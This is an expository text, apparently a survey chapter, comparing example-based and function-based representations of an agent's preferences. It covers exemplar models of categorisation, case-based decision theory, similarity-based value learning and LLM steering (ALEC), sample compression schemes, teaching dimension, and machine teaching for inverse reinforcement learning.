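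The probability also depends on sensitivity. At very high sensitivity, only the closest examples count, as in a vote with a small k. At zero sensitivity, all examples count equally, so the probability is the share of stored examples with the verdict "wanted", here one third. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* explains that between these extremes, the closest examples contribute most, but several close examples together still count for more than one.

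Attention can't rescue labelling B in the test with one hidden figure. Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the factors by which a difference in shape, colour or fill multiplies the similarity. Each is greater than 0 and at most 1. Figures with the same verdict as the hidden one differ from it in two features, and those with the opposite verdict differ in one or three. The total similarity on the correct side minus the total on the wrong side is

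$$(q_1q_2 + q_1q_3 + q_2q_3) - (q_1 + q_2 + q_3 + q_1q_2q_3) = (1-q_1)(1-q_2)(1-q_3) - 1.$$

This is negative for any attention weights and any sensitivity, so the model always favours the wrong verdict. Once the agent has stored the figure, its similarity to itself adds 1 to the correct side, and the verdict is correct as long as the agent gives some attention to all three features. The model can therefore reproduce labelling B from a full memory but can't extend it to a hidden figure. For labelling A with equal attention, the model judges every hidden figure correctly if each difference reduces similarity by more than about 38 per cent.

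In *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*, Nosofsky used people's mistakes in telling 16 stimuli apart to map the distances between them. Using this map, the model accurately predicted how people sorted the same stimuli in four different tasks. The assumption that attention changes the similarities from task to task was key to this accuracy. Nosofsky and Johansen likewise argue that similarity depends on context, and that exemplar models can therefore produce behaviour that looks like the use of rules or prototypes.

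This flexibility makes the results harder to interpret. A good fit with adjustable weights shows that stored examples are enough to explain the behaviour given the right weights, but those weights may encode most of the rule, as the colour-only similarity measure did earlier.

Researchers have also disagreed about how similarity falls with distance. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed exponential decline as a universal law in 1987, but Nosofsky (1988) reported that his own earlier data fitted a Gaussian curve, $e^{-d^2}$, better. In the worked example, the Gaussian curve reduces the similarity of the empty yellow triangle from 0.135 to 0.018 and raises the probability of "wanted" from 42 to 49 per cent. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* measures distance by adding up the differences when people can easily separate the features,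 as with shape and colour, and uses straight-line distance when they can't.

Because the model adds up similarities, a duplicate example can change its judgement. If the agent in the example stores the full purple square twice, the probability of "wanted" rises from 42 to 59 per cent, although the second copy adds no information about what the agent wants. *Is Generalization General?* notes that the model therefore predicts that people will generalise more broadly as they see more members of a category. A rival Bayesian theory predicts that they will generalise more narrowly, because if the category were large, some of the examples would probably have fallen further from the rest.

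### Adding up past results

People also use remembered cases to choose what to do. In the theory that Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed for decisions under uncertainty, a case has three parts: a past problem q, the act a that the person chose, and the result r. Faced with a new problem p, the person values each act by

$$U(a) = \sum_{(q,a,r) \in M} s(p,q)\,u(r),$$

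where M is the set of remembered cases, s(p, q) is the similarity of the two problems, and u(r) is how good the result was. The sum includes only cases in which the person chose that act, so an act nobody has tried is worth zero.

Suppose a shopper has bought red apples three times, with a utility of 2 each time, and green apples once, with a utility of 4. Each of those trips has a similarity of 0.5 to today's. Red apples are worth 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3, green apples are worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, and yellow apples, which she has never bought, are worth 0. She buys red apples, although green apples gave her more utility the one time she bought them.

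Gilboa and Schmeidler call the zero point of the utility scale the aspiration level. It is the utility of a result that leaves the person neither pleased nor disappointed. If the shopper expects more, the utilities of her past purchases fall.

| Rise in aspiration level | Red | Green | Yellow (never tried) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | −4.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

A buyer with a low aspiration level keeps buying what has been good enough, and one with a high level tries something new. In this theory, adding a constant to the utilities can change the choice, which is not true of an ordinary reward function. An agent that stores cases in this form must therefore also store the zero point.

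Giving every untried act the same value is often implausible. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997) describe a buyer considering a house in a neighbourhood where she once owned another. Her experience with the old house should influence her view of the new one, but the original formula gives it no weight. They replace s(p, q) with a similarity between problem-act pairs, so that results from one act can count towards the value of another. Driving on the left in New York may then be similar to driving on the right in London, although the acts are opposites.

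Their theorem shows how an observer could infer a person's similarity measure from choices alone. It assumes that the person can rank the available acts for every possible history of results, and that the rankings satisfy five conditions. Some similarity function then reproduces the rankings, and with four or more acts it is unique apart from rescaling and a shift common to all the acts. The most important condition is additivity. If the person prefers red apples to green after each of two histories, they must also prefer red after the history formed by adding the two histories' results.

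Gilboa and Schmeidler concede that additivity can fail in reasonable cases and don't present it as a requirement of rationality. The method also needs answers about imaginary histories in which the same past acts had different results. The 1997 theorem takes utilities as given, but Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) derive similarity and utility together from choices. In this framework, two people with the same memories and utilities can want different things because they see different cases as alike. *Theories and Cases in Decisions under Uncertainty* (Gilboa, Minardi and Samuelson, 2020) models an agent that gives weight to both general theories and similar past cases.

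### Similarity judgements from people and from language models

The similarity measures for the eight figures were easy to choose by hand. For actions described in words, the measure has to come from elsewhere, such as a language model. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a learner does better when its similarity measure resembles people's own.

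The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. One group of 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, honesty, fairness and difficulty, with 20 people to each scale. Another 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were. The researchers then took similarities for the same pairs from 20 language models, ranging from Doc2Vec, an early method of turning text into vectors, to GPT-4o. The models' similarities matched people's loosely at best, with rank correlations from 0.06 to 0.40.

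The learner couldn't change its similarity measure. It predicted the scores of new actions with kernel regression, which has the form

$$\hat y = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y.$$

Here y is the list of scores seen so far, $K_*$ holds the similarities between new and stored actions, and K holds the similarities among the stored ones. Multiplying by the inverse of K makes near-duplicates share their weight, so a repeated example does not count twice.

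In the first phase, the learner made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions. Each time, it picked one of a few available actions and received that action's human score with a little noise added. Wynn and colleagues recorded the mean score and, as a measure of safe exploration, the number of choices that scored below 50. In the second phase, the learner chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback, which tested generalisation.

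A more human-like similarity measure was associated with better choices on unseen actions. For morality, human-likeness had a correlation of 0.63 with the mean score and −0.69 with the number of bad choices. The correlation with the mean score was positive on nine of the ten scales. On the tenth, difficulty, it was −0.24, which Wynn and colleagues describe as not significant. They suspect that how hard an action seems depends too much on the individual.

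The results on safe exploration are more mixed. More human-like measures went with higher mean scores during learning on all ten scales, but for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty they also went with slightly more bad choices, defined as those scoring below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra bad choices scored just under 50, and that choices near 0 became rarer. If so, counting all bad choices equally was a poor measure of harm.

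The theory in the paper predicts that errors in $K_*$ harm predictions more than equal errors in $K$, so the agent mainly needs to know which stored cases a new case resembles. The results support this. For morality on unseen actions, the correlation with the mean score was 0.77 when the researchers compared only similarities between seen and unseen actions, and 0.50 when they compared only those among seen actions.

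Correlations across 20 models can't rule out that the more human-like models were better in other ways, but two further tests help. Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's similarities towards people's, and every model's performance improved. They also compared people's similarities with an arbitrary measure that treated two actions as alike if their descriptions had about the same number of characters.

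| Similarity measure, learning morality | Mean score, learning | Bad choices per 1,000 | Mean score, unseen actions | Bad choices per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people's ratings | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 | 18 |
| length of description | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 | 438 |

When the task was instead to choose actions with long descriptions, the length measure did better during learning, with a mean score of 80.4 against 70.2. In simulations with artificial scores, a sufficiently corrupted similarity measure did worse than a standard method that ignored similarity.

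People may judge two actions to be alike partly because both are wrong. Their similarity ratings would then already contain some of the moral judgements the learner was supposed to acquire. In the simulations, Wynn and colleagues built the uncorrupted similarities directly from the scores, so this overlap was guaranteed. The experiment supports using people's similarity judgements when feedback is scarce, but it relied on 1,225 averaged similarity ratings, many more than the 25 moral scores the learner had to discover.

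### Steering a language model from a memory of scored texts

*Sample Efficient Alignment Learning With Episodic Control* (Do, Tran and colleagues, 2025) uses stored examples to guide what a language model writes, without changing the model. Its method, ALEC, is for cases where feedback is hard to obtain. ALEC can query a reward model for a score only 1,000 times, after which it must rely on its memory.

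To fill the memory, the language model answers training prompts piece by piece, and the reward model scores each finished answer. A sentence encoder, a network that turns text into a vector, converts the prompt and each partial answer into an entry, so one scored answer can produce several stored examples. The value of each entry is the final score, reduced by 10 per cent for every piece still to come.

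When the language model later answers a new prompt, it proposes 15 continuations at each step. ALEC encodes the text that each would produce and estimates its value from the five nearest entries:

$$\hat v(s) = \frac{\sum_j \cos(s,s_j)\,M[s_j]}{\sum_j \cos(s,s_j)}.$$

M[s_j] is the value stored with entry $s_j$, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If three neighbours have values of 2, 1 and −1 and cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the estimate is (1.8 + 0.8 − 0.7) / 2.4, or 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a plain average. Cosines vary much less than the exponential similarities of the generalised context model, so ALEC selects entries mainly by picking the neighbours, and weighting them adds little further selection.

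ALEC takes the continuation with the best estimate if it leads the second best by more than a tenth of the standard deviation of the 15 estimates. Otherwise, it takes the continuation to which the language model assigns the highest probability.

When ALEC adds an entry, it also moves the stored values of sufficiently similar neighbours towards the new value, with larger shifts for closer neighbours. If there are five equally similar neighbours, each of their values moves a tenth of the way. The order in which ALEC adds entries matters because it uses the incomplete memory to choose continuations while it is still collecting scores. It starts with prompts whose estimated value is high or whose neighbours have widely varying values.

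Do and colleagues compared ALEC with DPO and with five trained scorers, which are networks trained on the same 1,000 scores to rate partial answers. The five scorers come from three methods, two of which have two versions. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the reward model scored the guided answer higher than the base model's ordinary answer, for pieces of up to 256 and up to 40 tokens. The columns for trained scorers show the best of the five in each case, and the DPO column shows the better of two settings.

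| Base model and task | ALEC, 256 | Best trained scorer, 256 | ALEC, 40 | Best trained scorer, 40 | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, harmlessness | 60.9 | 53.4 | 60.9 | 51.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2, helpfulness | 61.6 | 50.8 | 61.8 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| Llama 2, summaries | 52.6 | 53.4 | 51.1 | 50.5 | 50.0 |
| Vicuna, harmlessness | 73.4 | 61.7 | 72.9 | 56.9 | 50.5 |
| Vicuna, helpfulness | 54.4 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 45.8 | 53.6 |
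| Vicuna, summaries | 51.6 | 59.9 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 50.1 |
| Mistral, harmlessness | 56.9 | 56.7 | 53.7 | 55.3 | 47.3 |
| Mistral, helpfulness | 51.9 | 47.5 | 52.0 | 46.6 | 53.6 |
| Mistral, summaries | 55.8 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 52.1 |

ALEC beats the best trained scorer in 14 of the 18 comparisons. It loses on summaries with all three models when the pieces are long, and on harmlessness with Mistral when they are short. DPO beats it in three more cases, all on helpfulness. Comparing ALEC with the best of five scorers is a demanding test because nobody would know in advance which scorer to use. No single scorer comes close to ALEC's average for any of the three models.

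The advantage is real but narrower than it looks from the largest numbers. The 73.4 for Vicuna was with five neighbours, and it drops to 61.8 with three and 65.6 with ten. The reward model that supplied the scores also judged the results. When Do and colleagues had another language model compare answers from Llama 2, it called 62 to 79 per cent of the harmlessness comparisons a draw, and ALEC's wins exceeded its losses by only 2 to 6 points. ALEC's lead was clearer on helpfulness and summaries.

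A memory of 1,000 scores is also a weak substitute for the reward model. When the reward model picked the best of several complete answers from Vicuna, its picks beat the base model's answers about 86 to 88 per cent of the time on each of the three tasks. ALEC came within 13 percentage points of that rate on harmlessness but fell more than 30 points short on the other two tasks.

Changing the similarity measure had a large effect. With Llama 2 and long pieces, using vectors from the language model itself reduced the win rate from 60.9 to 54.3 per cent on harmlessness and from 61.6 to 56.1 per cent on helpfulness. ALEC still won 52.3 and 56.0 per cent on these tasks when it used the farthest entries instead of the nearest, while picking continuations at random won only about 46 per cent on both. These results suggest that distant examples provide some useful information, although Do and colleagues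 say they provide little or none. The farthest entries still get weights that depend on similarity, which may be enough to rank the candidates. The fallback to the most probable continuation may also account for some of the gain, but the paper has no run that used only the fallback.

ALEC had room for 10,000 entries and never filled it, so the study tests how well examples work when feedback is scarce, not when storage is. Do and colleagues also compared memories built from 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples, which took up about 1, 9 and 85 megabytes. Harmlessness improved by about 7 per cent from the smallest memory to the largest, while helpfulness was best at 1,000 samples. This gives some idea of how memory size affects performance, but ALEC never had to choose which entries to discard.

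### Acting on examples of success

ALEC estimates the value of each option by looking up similar cases. An agent can instead learn how to act from examples, without first fitting a separate reward function. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) gave simulated robots 200 examples of finished tasks, such as an open drawer, but no record of how the drawer had been opened.

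Their method trains a classifier C to tell situations and actions that lead to success from random ones. They weight the training data so that the ratio C/(1 − C) equals the probability of future success, with later success counting for less. For a state s and action a, followed by s′ and a′, this ratio satisfies

$$\frac{C(s,a)}{1-C(s,a)} = (1-\gamma)\,p(\text{success} \mid s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{C(s',a')}{1-C(s',a')}\right].$$

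The success examples train the classifier to recognise finished tasks. The classifier then learns to rate earlier states from its own predictions for the next step, and the robot learns to choose actions that the classifier rates highly.

The equation has the same form as the standard one for discounted reward, with (1 − γ)p(success | s) as the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that when the agent keeps a separate entry for every state and action, their updates are on average the same as learning from that reward. The method therefore optimises an implicit reward function, although it needs no separate reward model. It did better than earlier methods on all seven manipulation tasks in the main comparison. The earlier methods made no progress on picking objects from a bin or hammering a nail. It also learned from camera images to reach for objects whose sizes did not appear in the examples,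 but it struggled with image versions of the harder tasks.

Examples of success don't show how often a strategy fails, so they can't settle which of two strategies is better, as a reward function would. Suppose a user tries one strategy 10 times and another 100 times, and supplies ten successes from each. The first always works and the second works one time in ten, but the examples look equally good. The agent therefore has to assume how often the user tried each strategy. Eysenbach and colleagues mostly assume that the user visited each state as often as the agent does. This can go wrong if, for example, a person tidies objects onto shelves at eye level and the robot works mainly near the floor, because the robot would then conclude that the higher shelves are better. They also analyse a cautious version that assumes the least favourable frequencies, under which the best policy tries to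 reach many of the examples and not just the easiest ones. In either version, the robot acts from its networks once trained and no longer needs the examples.

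## Converting examples into a function and a function into examples

In experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues used examples of success to train a function that rates actions. An agent can also turn a function into examples by applying it to a few well-chosen cases and storing those cases with their ratings. It can then discard the function, provided that the interpreter can later rebuild it from the examples.

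### Rebuilding a function from a few examples

Suppose an agent wants apples above a certain weight and has judged 1,000 of them. It can keep only its judgement of the lightest apple it wanted. If that apple weighed 142 grams, the rule "wanted at 142 grams or more" reproduces all 1,000 judgements.

Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, defined the general form of this procedure, now called a sample compression scheme. A scheme belongs to a class of functions, here all the possible cut-offs, and has two parts. The compression map κ takes any list S of cases labelled by a function in the class and selects k of them, the kernel. The reconstruction map ρ takes the kernel and any case, and outputs a verdict. For every case $x_i$ in the original list, the two maps must satisfy

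$$\rho(\kappa(S), x_i) = v(x_i),$$

where $v(x_i)$ is the original verdict. The size k has to stay the same however long the list is. For the apples, k is 1.

The scheme is guaranteed to reproduce only the verdicts in the list. If the agent's real cut-off is 140 grams and the agent has never judged an apple between 140 and 142 grams, the rebuilt rule wrongly rejects a 141-gram apple. However, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that a function rebuilt from few examples is likely to judge most new cases correctly.

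If the agent wants apples whose weight and sweetness both lie within certain limits, the wanted apples fill a rectangle. Floyd and Warmuth describe a scheme for this class that keeps the wanted examples furthest in each of the four directions and rebuilds the smallest rectangle around them. Two separate rectangles take eight examples, plus 5.1 bits to tell the interpreter which four belong together, since there are 35 ways to split eight examples into two groups of four. Littlestone and Warmuth allow for such information in an extended version of their scheme.

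### Support vectors

A support vector machine separates wanted from unwanted cases with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on both sides. Moran and Yehudayoff, in *Proper PAC learning is compressing*, give it as an example of how learning and compression are related. Suppose the agent wants the points (3, 1), (4, 5) and (5, 0) but not (1, 1), (0, 4) and (0, 2). The boundary is the line where the first feature equals 2. Only (3, 1) and (1, 1), the support vectors, lie on the edges of the gap. Training on those two points alone gives the same boundary, so the agent can discard the other four.

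The agent can write the resulting score in two ways:

$$f(x) = x_1 - 2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(3,1)\cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1,1)\cdot x - 2.$$

An agent can store the same preference as a function or as examples. The function is a weighted sum with weights of 1 and 0. The example-based version compares a new case with one wanted and one unwanted example, using the dot product to measure similarity. A positive score means "wanted". The two versions agree on every case, so nobody could tell from the agent's verdicts which one it had stored.

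### How many examples a class of functions needs

Learning theorists measure the richness of a class of functions by its VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that its functions can label in every possible way. The weight cut-offs have a VC dimension of 1, because no cut-off accepts a light apple and rejects a heavier one. The six one-feature rules for the eight figures have a VC dimension of 2. They can label a full purple square and an empty purple triangle in all four ways, but three figures have eight possible labellings, which would take eight rules.

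Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every class with finite VC dimension d has a compression scheme of fixed size. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) proved that it does, with schemes of size exponential in d. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reduce this to $O(d^2\log^2 d)$ examples and $O(d\log^2 d)$ extra bits in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, a preprint whose proof they credit to a system of AI agents. Floyd and Warmuth's conjecture that a constant multiple of d examples is always enough remains open.

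The new scheme requires the interpreter to have every function in the class, listed in a fixed order. Most of the stored examples have no verdict. For each way the class can label these examples, the interpreter picks the first function on its list that labels them that way. It then uses the stored examples with verdicts to set the weights of the chosen functions, and judges new cases by a weighted vote. Cai and colleagues count only the examples and extra bits, not the memory for the list, and their result sets no limit on the computation needed.

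### The teaching dimension

A compression scheme has to work with the cases the agent has met, while a teacher who knows the function can choose the cases. The teaching dimension of a function is the smallest number of labelled examples that fit it and no other function in its class.

Labelling A has a teaching dimension of 2 among the six one-feature rules. A full purple square judged "wanted" leaves three possible rules, and an empty purple triangle judged "wanted" rules out two of them, because the two figures share only their colour. With 20 features, two examples are still enough if both are purple and differ in every other feature, but they take 42 bits to store, while the rule takes 5.3.

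The teaching dimension depends on the class as well as on the function. If the class also contains the rules "odd number of features on" and "even number on", the two purple examples also fit the odd rule, so labelling A needs a third example. If the class contains all 256 labellings, the teacher has to show all eight figures. For cut-offs in whole grams, two examples are enough, such as a wanted apple of 142 grams and an unwanted one of 141. If the cut-off can be any real number, no finite set of examples singles it out, although one example was enough to fit the list of 1,000 apples.

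A private convention can reduce the number of examples further. Suppose the teacher and the learner agree that the teacher will show one wanted figure, and that the feature that matters is the one whose on-or-off setting differs from the other two. An empty purple triangle then means "purple", since purple is its only feature that is on, and a full yellow square means "yellow". Each of the six rules has its own figure, so one example is enough, although without the convention it would fit three rules.

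Some versions of the teaching dimension forbid such codes. The "no-clash" version doesn't allow two functions to have example sets that each also fit the other function. The convention above breaks this condition, because the example for "purple", an empty purple triangle, also fits "triangle", and the example for "triangle", a full purple triangle, also fits "purple". *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (2026) claims that for finite classes the no-clash version never exceeds the VC dimension, and bases its proof on a compression scheme.

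### Comparisons for a reward with two features

Suppose an agent scores apples by $R = w_1 \times \text{firmness} + w_2 \times \text{sweetness}$. The ranking depends only on the direction of $(w_1, w_2)$, since multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change which apples score higher. Let the true direction be 30 degrees, which gives weights of about 0.87 and 0.50.

If the agent prefers apple x to apple y, then $w \cdot (x - y) > 0$, so the weight vector $w$ can point in any direction less than 90 degrees from $x - y$. These directions form a half-plane. A learner who doesn't know the weights can choose each pair so that the answer halves the remaining range of directions, from 360 degrees to 180, then 90. The range is 1.4 degrees after eight comparisons and 0.7 after nine, so the learner needs nine to narrow it to less than one degree.

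A teacher who knows the weights needs only two.

| Preferred apple compared with the other | Directions allowed |
|---|---|
| 0.49 less firm, 0.87 sweeter | 29.5° to 209.5° |
| 0.51 firmer, 0.86 less sweet | −149.5° to 30.5° |
| both comparisons | 29.5° to 30.5° |

One comparison always leaves half of all directions possible for the weights. With k features, the teacher needs at least k comparisons to specify the weights closely, because with fewer, the learner could change the weights without limit in some direction and still agree with every comparison.

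The teacher's two comparisons are informative because they are nearly ties. In each, the better apple is worth about 0.009 more than the other, while an equally large difference in the best direction would be worth 1. A person would find such pairs hard to judge, and a mistake on either would rule out the true direction.

### What the comparisons cost in bits

Specifying one of 360 directions takes 8.5 bits. Each of the teacher's two comparisons contains two apples with two features each. At 8 bits per feature, a comparison takes 32 bits if the agent records the preference by listing the preferred apple first. The two comparisons together take 64 bits, more than seven times as many as the direction they determine.

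The agent could save memory by storing only the boundary of each half-plane to the nearest degree. Each boundary takes 8.5 bits, so two take 17, twice as many as the direction. If the interpreter includes the rule that the boundaries are always one degree apart, it can compute the second from the first. The agent then stores only 8.5 bits, but those bits encode the direction in another form.

The learner's nine comparisons can take less memory than the teacher's two. If a fixed procedure chooses each question from the earlier answers, the interpreter can regenerate the questions, so the agent needs to store only the nine one-bit answers. Storing the direction also takes nine bits, rounded up to a whole number.

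We therefore can't tell much about memory use from the number of examples unless we also know how precise they are. Littlestone and Warmuth placed no limit on the length of a kernel's encoding, and noted that its points could be real numbers of any precision. Cai and colleagues describe this unlimited precision as an advantage of compression schemes, because descriptions of bounded length can specify only finitely many functions, while one example can pick a cut-off from infinitely many. An agent with a fixed memory budget doesn't have this advantage. If it stores each apple's weight in 8 bits, one wanted apple can distinguish at most 256 cut-offs, as many as an 8-bit number can.

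### Choosing demonstrations for a learner

Demonstrations constrain a reward function in the same way as comparisons. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to find a small set of demonstrations from which a learner can recover an expert's behaviour. If the expert takes action a in state s, then for every alternative b,

$$w \cdot (\mu(s,a) - \mu(s,b)) \ge 0.$$

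Here $\mu(s,a)$ lists the expected discounted total of each feature if the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its usual policy. Each alternative action restricts the weights to a half-space. The weights that satisfy the constraints for every state are exactly those under which the expert's policy is optimal, so the teacher doesn't need to narrow them further.

Their smallest example is a grid of two rows and three columns. The top left cell ends the run, the top middle cell is grey and the others are white. From the top right cell, the expert avoids the grey cell by going round through the bottom row. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole policy comes down to two constraints:

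$$-w_{\text{white}} \ge 0, \qquad 2.539\,w_{\text{white}} - w_{\text{grey}} \ge 0.$$

If the penalty for a white cell is 1, the penalty for a grey one must be at least 2.539 for the detour to be worthwhile. These constraints leave a 21.5-degree range of directions, all of which produce the same behaviour. Seventeen evenly spaced directions would always include one in a range that wide, so about 4.1 bits are enough for this task. A single demonstration from the top right cell implies both constraints. Brown and Niekum also show a demonstration from a different start, which leaves a 45-degree range and doesn't even establish that grey is worse than white.

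For larger problems, their algorithm has three steps:

1. It computes the half-space constraints for the expert's whole policy.
2. It removes redundant constraints by linear programming. To test a constraint, it leaves it out and checks whether any weights that satisfy the others can violate it. If none can, the constraint is redundant.
3. It repeatedly picks the demonstration that implies the most constraints not yet covered, until it has covered them all. This is the greedy method for the set cover problem.

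Brown and Niekum tested the algorithm on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was one cell and the right action in it. They compared it with an earlier method that picks demonstrations to shrink the volume of possible weights, which they estimated from ten million random points.

| Method | Demonstrations | Wrong actions learned | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| set cover | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1 |
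| set cover, redundant constraints kept | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12 |
| smallest volume | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method stops too early when two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher shows both. Together, the two constraints require an exact equality. The set of weights that satisfies it has zero volume, so the method measures no remaining uncertainty even if most of the weights are still undetermined.

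Fewer than seventeen demonstrations may be enough. Brown and Niekum describe the greedy method as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation, but that guarantee concerns how many constraints a fixed number of demonstrations can cover. The standard guarantee for the number of demonstrations needed to cover every constraint is weaker. It allows the greedy method to exceed the minimum by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

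The chosen set contains few examples, but it takes almost as many bits to store as the complete policy. Naming one of 81 cells and one of four actions takes about 8.3 bits, so 17.2 demonstrations take about 143. The complete policy, a table of the right action in every cell, takes 162, while eight weights at 8 bits each take 64. The demonstrations also need an interpreter that knows the grid and can solve for the best behaviour.

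### The same demonstrations and different learners

A teacher can choose a minimal set of examples only by assuming how the learner will interpret them. Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, therefore define the teaching dimension for a task and a learner together. They prove that for any demonstration that omits at least one state, there are two learners who use the same inference method but whose actions have different effects, and who derive different policies from it. In one of their examples, an action that always works for one learner usually fails for the other, and no single demonstration teaches both to act well under the same reward function.

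Learners can also differ in what they assume about the teacher. Brown and Niekum built a learner that expects informative demonstrations and compares the one it receives with what a good teacher would have shown under other rewards. In a short chain of orange, white and black states, one demonstration fits several policies. An ordinary learner treats rewards that lead to any of these policies as equally likely. Brown and Niekum's learner infers that orange and black are equally good and both better than white, because a teacher with other preferences would have chosen a different route.

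Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023) point out in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* that most work on machine teaching assumes the teacher knows the learner's method. Their teacher lacks this knowledge, so in each round it has to infer the learner's current policy from one route the learner takes and choose the next demonstration accordingly. An agent that stores examples for its own later use avoids this problem as long as its interpreter doesn't change.

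### Teaching across several environments

Even unlimited feedback may not determine the reward if it all comes from one environment. Suppose an agent gives full figures a weight of 1 and purple figures a weight of 2, but every figure in its environment is purple. The figures it compares can then differ only in fill. A learner with the correct weight on fill but a weight of −5 on purple would agree with every comparison, yet it would wrongly rank yellow figures above purple ones in another environment.

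In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove the general result. If a second environment has differences between outcomes that no combination of differences in the first can produce, some reward function fits all possible feedback from the first environment but conflicts with feedback from the second. To prove this, they change the true reward function's weights in a direction that affects no comparison in the first environment, by enough to reverse a comparison in the second.

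They also compared four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons of two routes, corrections and halts. In a correction, a person supplies a better route from the same start. Halting the agent implies that staying put is better than going on. With unlimited feedback in one environment, comparisons leave the fewest candidate rewards. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since each of the other three is equivalent to a restricted set of comparisons. For example, a comparison can rank two bad routes, which a demonstration never does. Showing that comparisons leave strictly fewer rewards requires the extra assumption that the other kinds of feedback don't already imply every comparison.

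The order changes on a small budget. Larian and colleagues drew between 1 and 20 random pieces of feedback in a six-cell grid and measured what share of the possible weights remained. Demonstrations left the smallest share at every budget, and comparisons came close only at 15 to 20 queries. They say that comparisons overtake demonstrations as the budget grows, but their curves do not cross within 20 queries. Counting queries also favours demonstrations, because each one counts as a single query but constrains every choice along a whole route. The gap could be smaller if feedback were measured in bits.

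Larian and colleagues' teaching algorithm extends Brown and Niekum's set cover. It first picks environments that together make all the constraints available, then picks feedback within them. They tested it on grids and on mazes with lava, with 50 layouts of each, and kept ten layouts out of the teaching. They compared it with a teacher that chose feedback at random with the same budget. Rewards learned from the algorithm's feedback led to no loss on the unseen grids and almost none on the unseen mazes, whichever kind of feedback the teacher used. Random feedback did worse in every case. With demonstrations, the algorithm used 4.3 grids and 5.5 mazes on average, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random choice. Halting feedback needed 12 mazes, and in the paper's map of individual mazes it still left an average loss of 0.188, while the other three kinds left none.

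The algorithm also covered every constraint, but it was guaranteed to, because it keeps adding feedback until all are covered. The results on unseen layouts are better evidence, though they come from small, deterministic environments with error-free feedback and a teacher that knows the true reward, and the unseen layouts were of the same kind as those used for teaching. These results suggest that an agent that has to store examples should take them from several different environments instead of collecting many from one.

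### One pair of examples, three functions

Suppose an agent has stored only two examples, a full purple square and an empty purple triangle, both labeled "wanted". The function they represent depends on the interpreter.

| Interpreter | Figures judged "wanted" |
|---|---|
| assumes a one-feature rule | the four purple ones (labelling A) |
| assumes the rule "odd" or the rule "even" | the four with an odd number of features on (labelling B) |
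| compares overall similarity | all eight |

In the first two rows, the examples encode a function. The interpreter has a short list of functions, and the examples determine which one it uses, as an index number would. An example set used this way is therefore a compact reward function in an unusual notation, usually one that is longer than necessary. Similarly, a language model that turns a person's comparisons into written principles changes the form in which the agent stores its preferences. The two forms differ in how the interpreter uses the stored material, and the three interpreters in the table respond differently to further examples.

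Suppose the agent adds a third example, a full purple triangle judged "unwanted". No one-feature rule fits all three examples, so the first interpreter has to ignore one of them or consider a larger class of functions. The second interpreter changes nothing, because the new figure has two features on and is already "unwanted" under labelling B. The third interpreter, using the generalised context model with equal attention and a sensitivity of 3, changes two figures to "unwanted", the full purple triangle and the full yellow triangle next to it, and still labels the other six "wanted".

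## Which form judges new cases better

The three interpreters in the last example agreed on both stored verdicts but disagreed about other figures, so an agent that matches the stored verdicts still needs another reason to trust its judgement of a new case. Learning theory offers three guarantees, each with its own assumptions, and not all of them favour rules.

### Guarantees for small classes and small example sets

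Suppose an agent settles on a finite class H of possible rules before it sees any judgements. It then finds a rule in H that fits all m of its examples. Suppose also that the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source. A rule that misjudges more than a share ε of cases gets m random examples right with a probability of at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon m}$. There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits every example is below $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$. This chance is at most δ if

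$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

This is the Occam bound. With that many examples, every rule in H that fits them all has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If naming a rule takes 100 bits, ln|H| is 69.3. For an error of at most 5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the agent needs (69.3 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 1,450 examples. A 10,000-bit class needs about 139,000. The 40 one-feature rules for figures with 20 features need only 134. The class of all labellings of those figures would need 14.5 million examples, far more than the roughly one million figures that exist, so the bound is not useful there.

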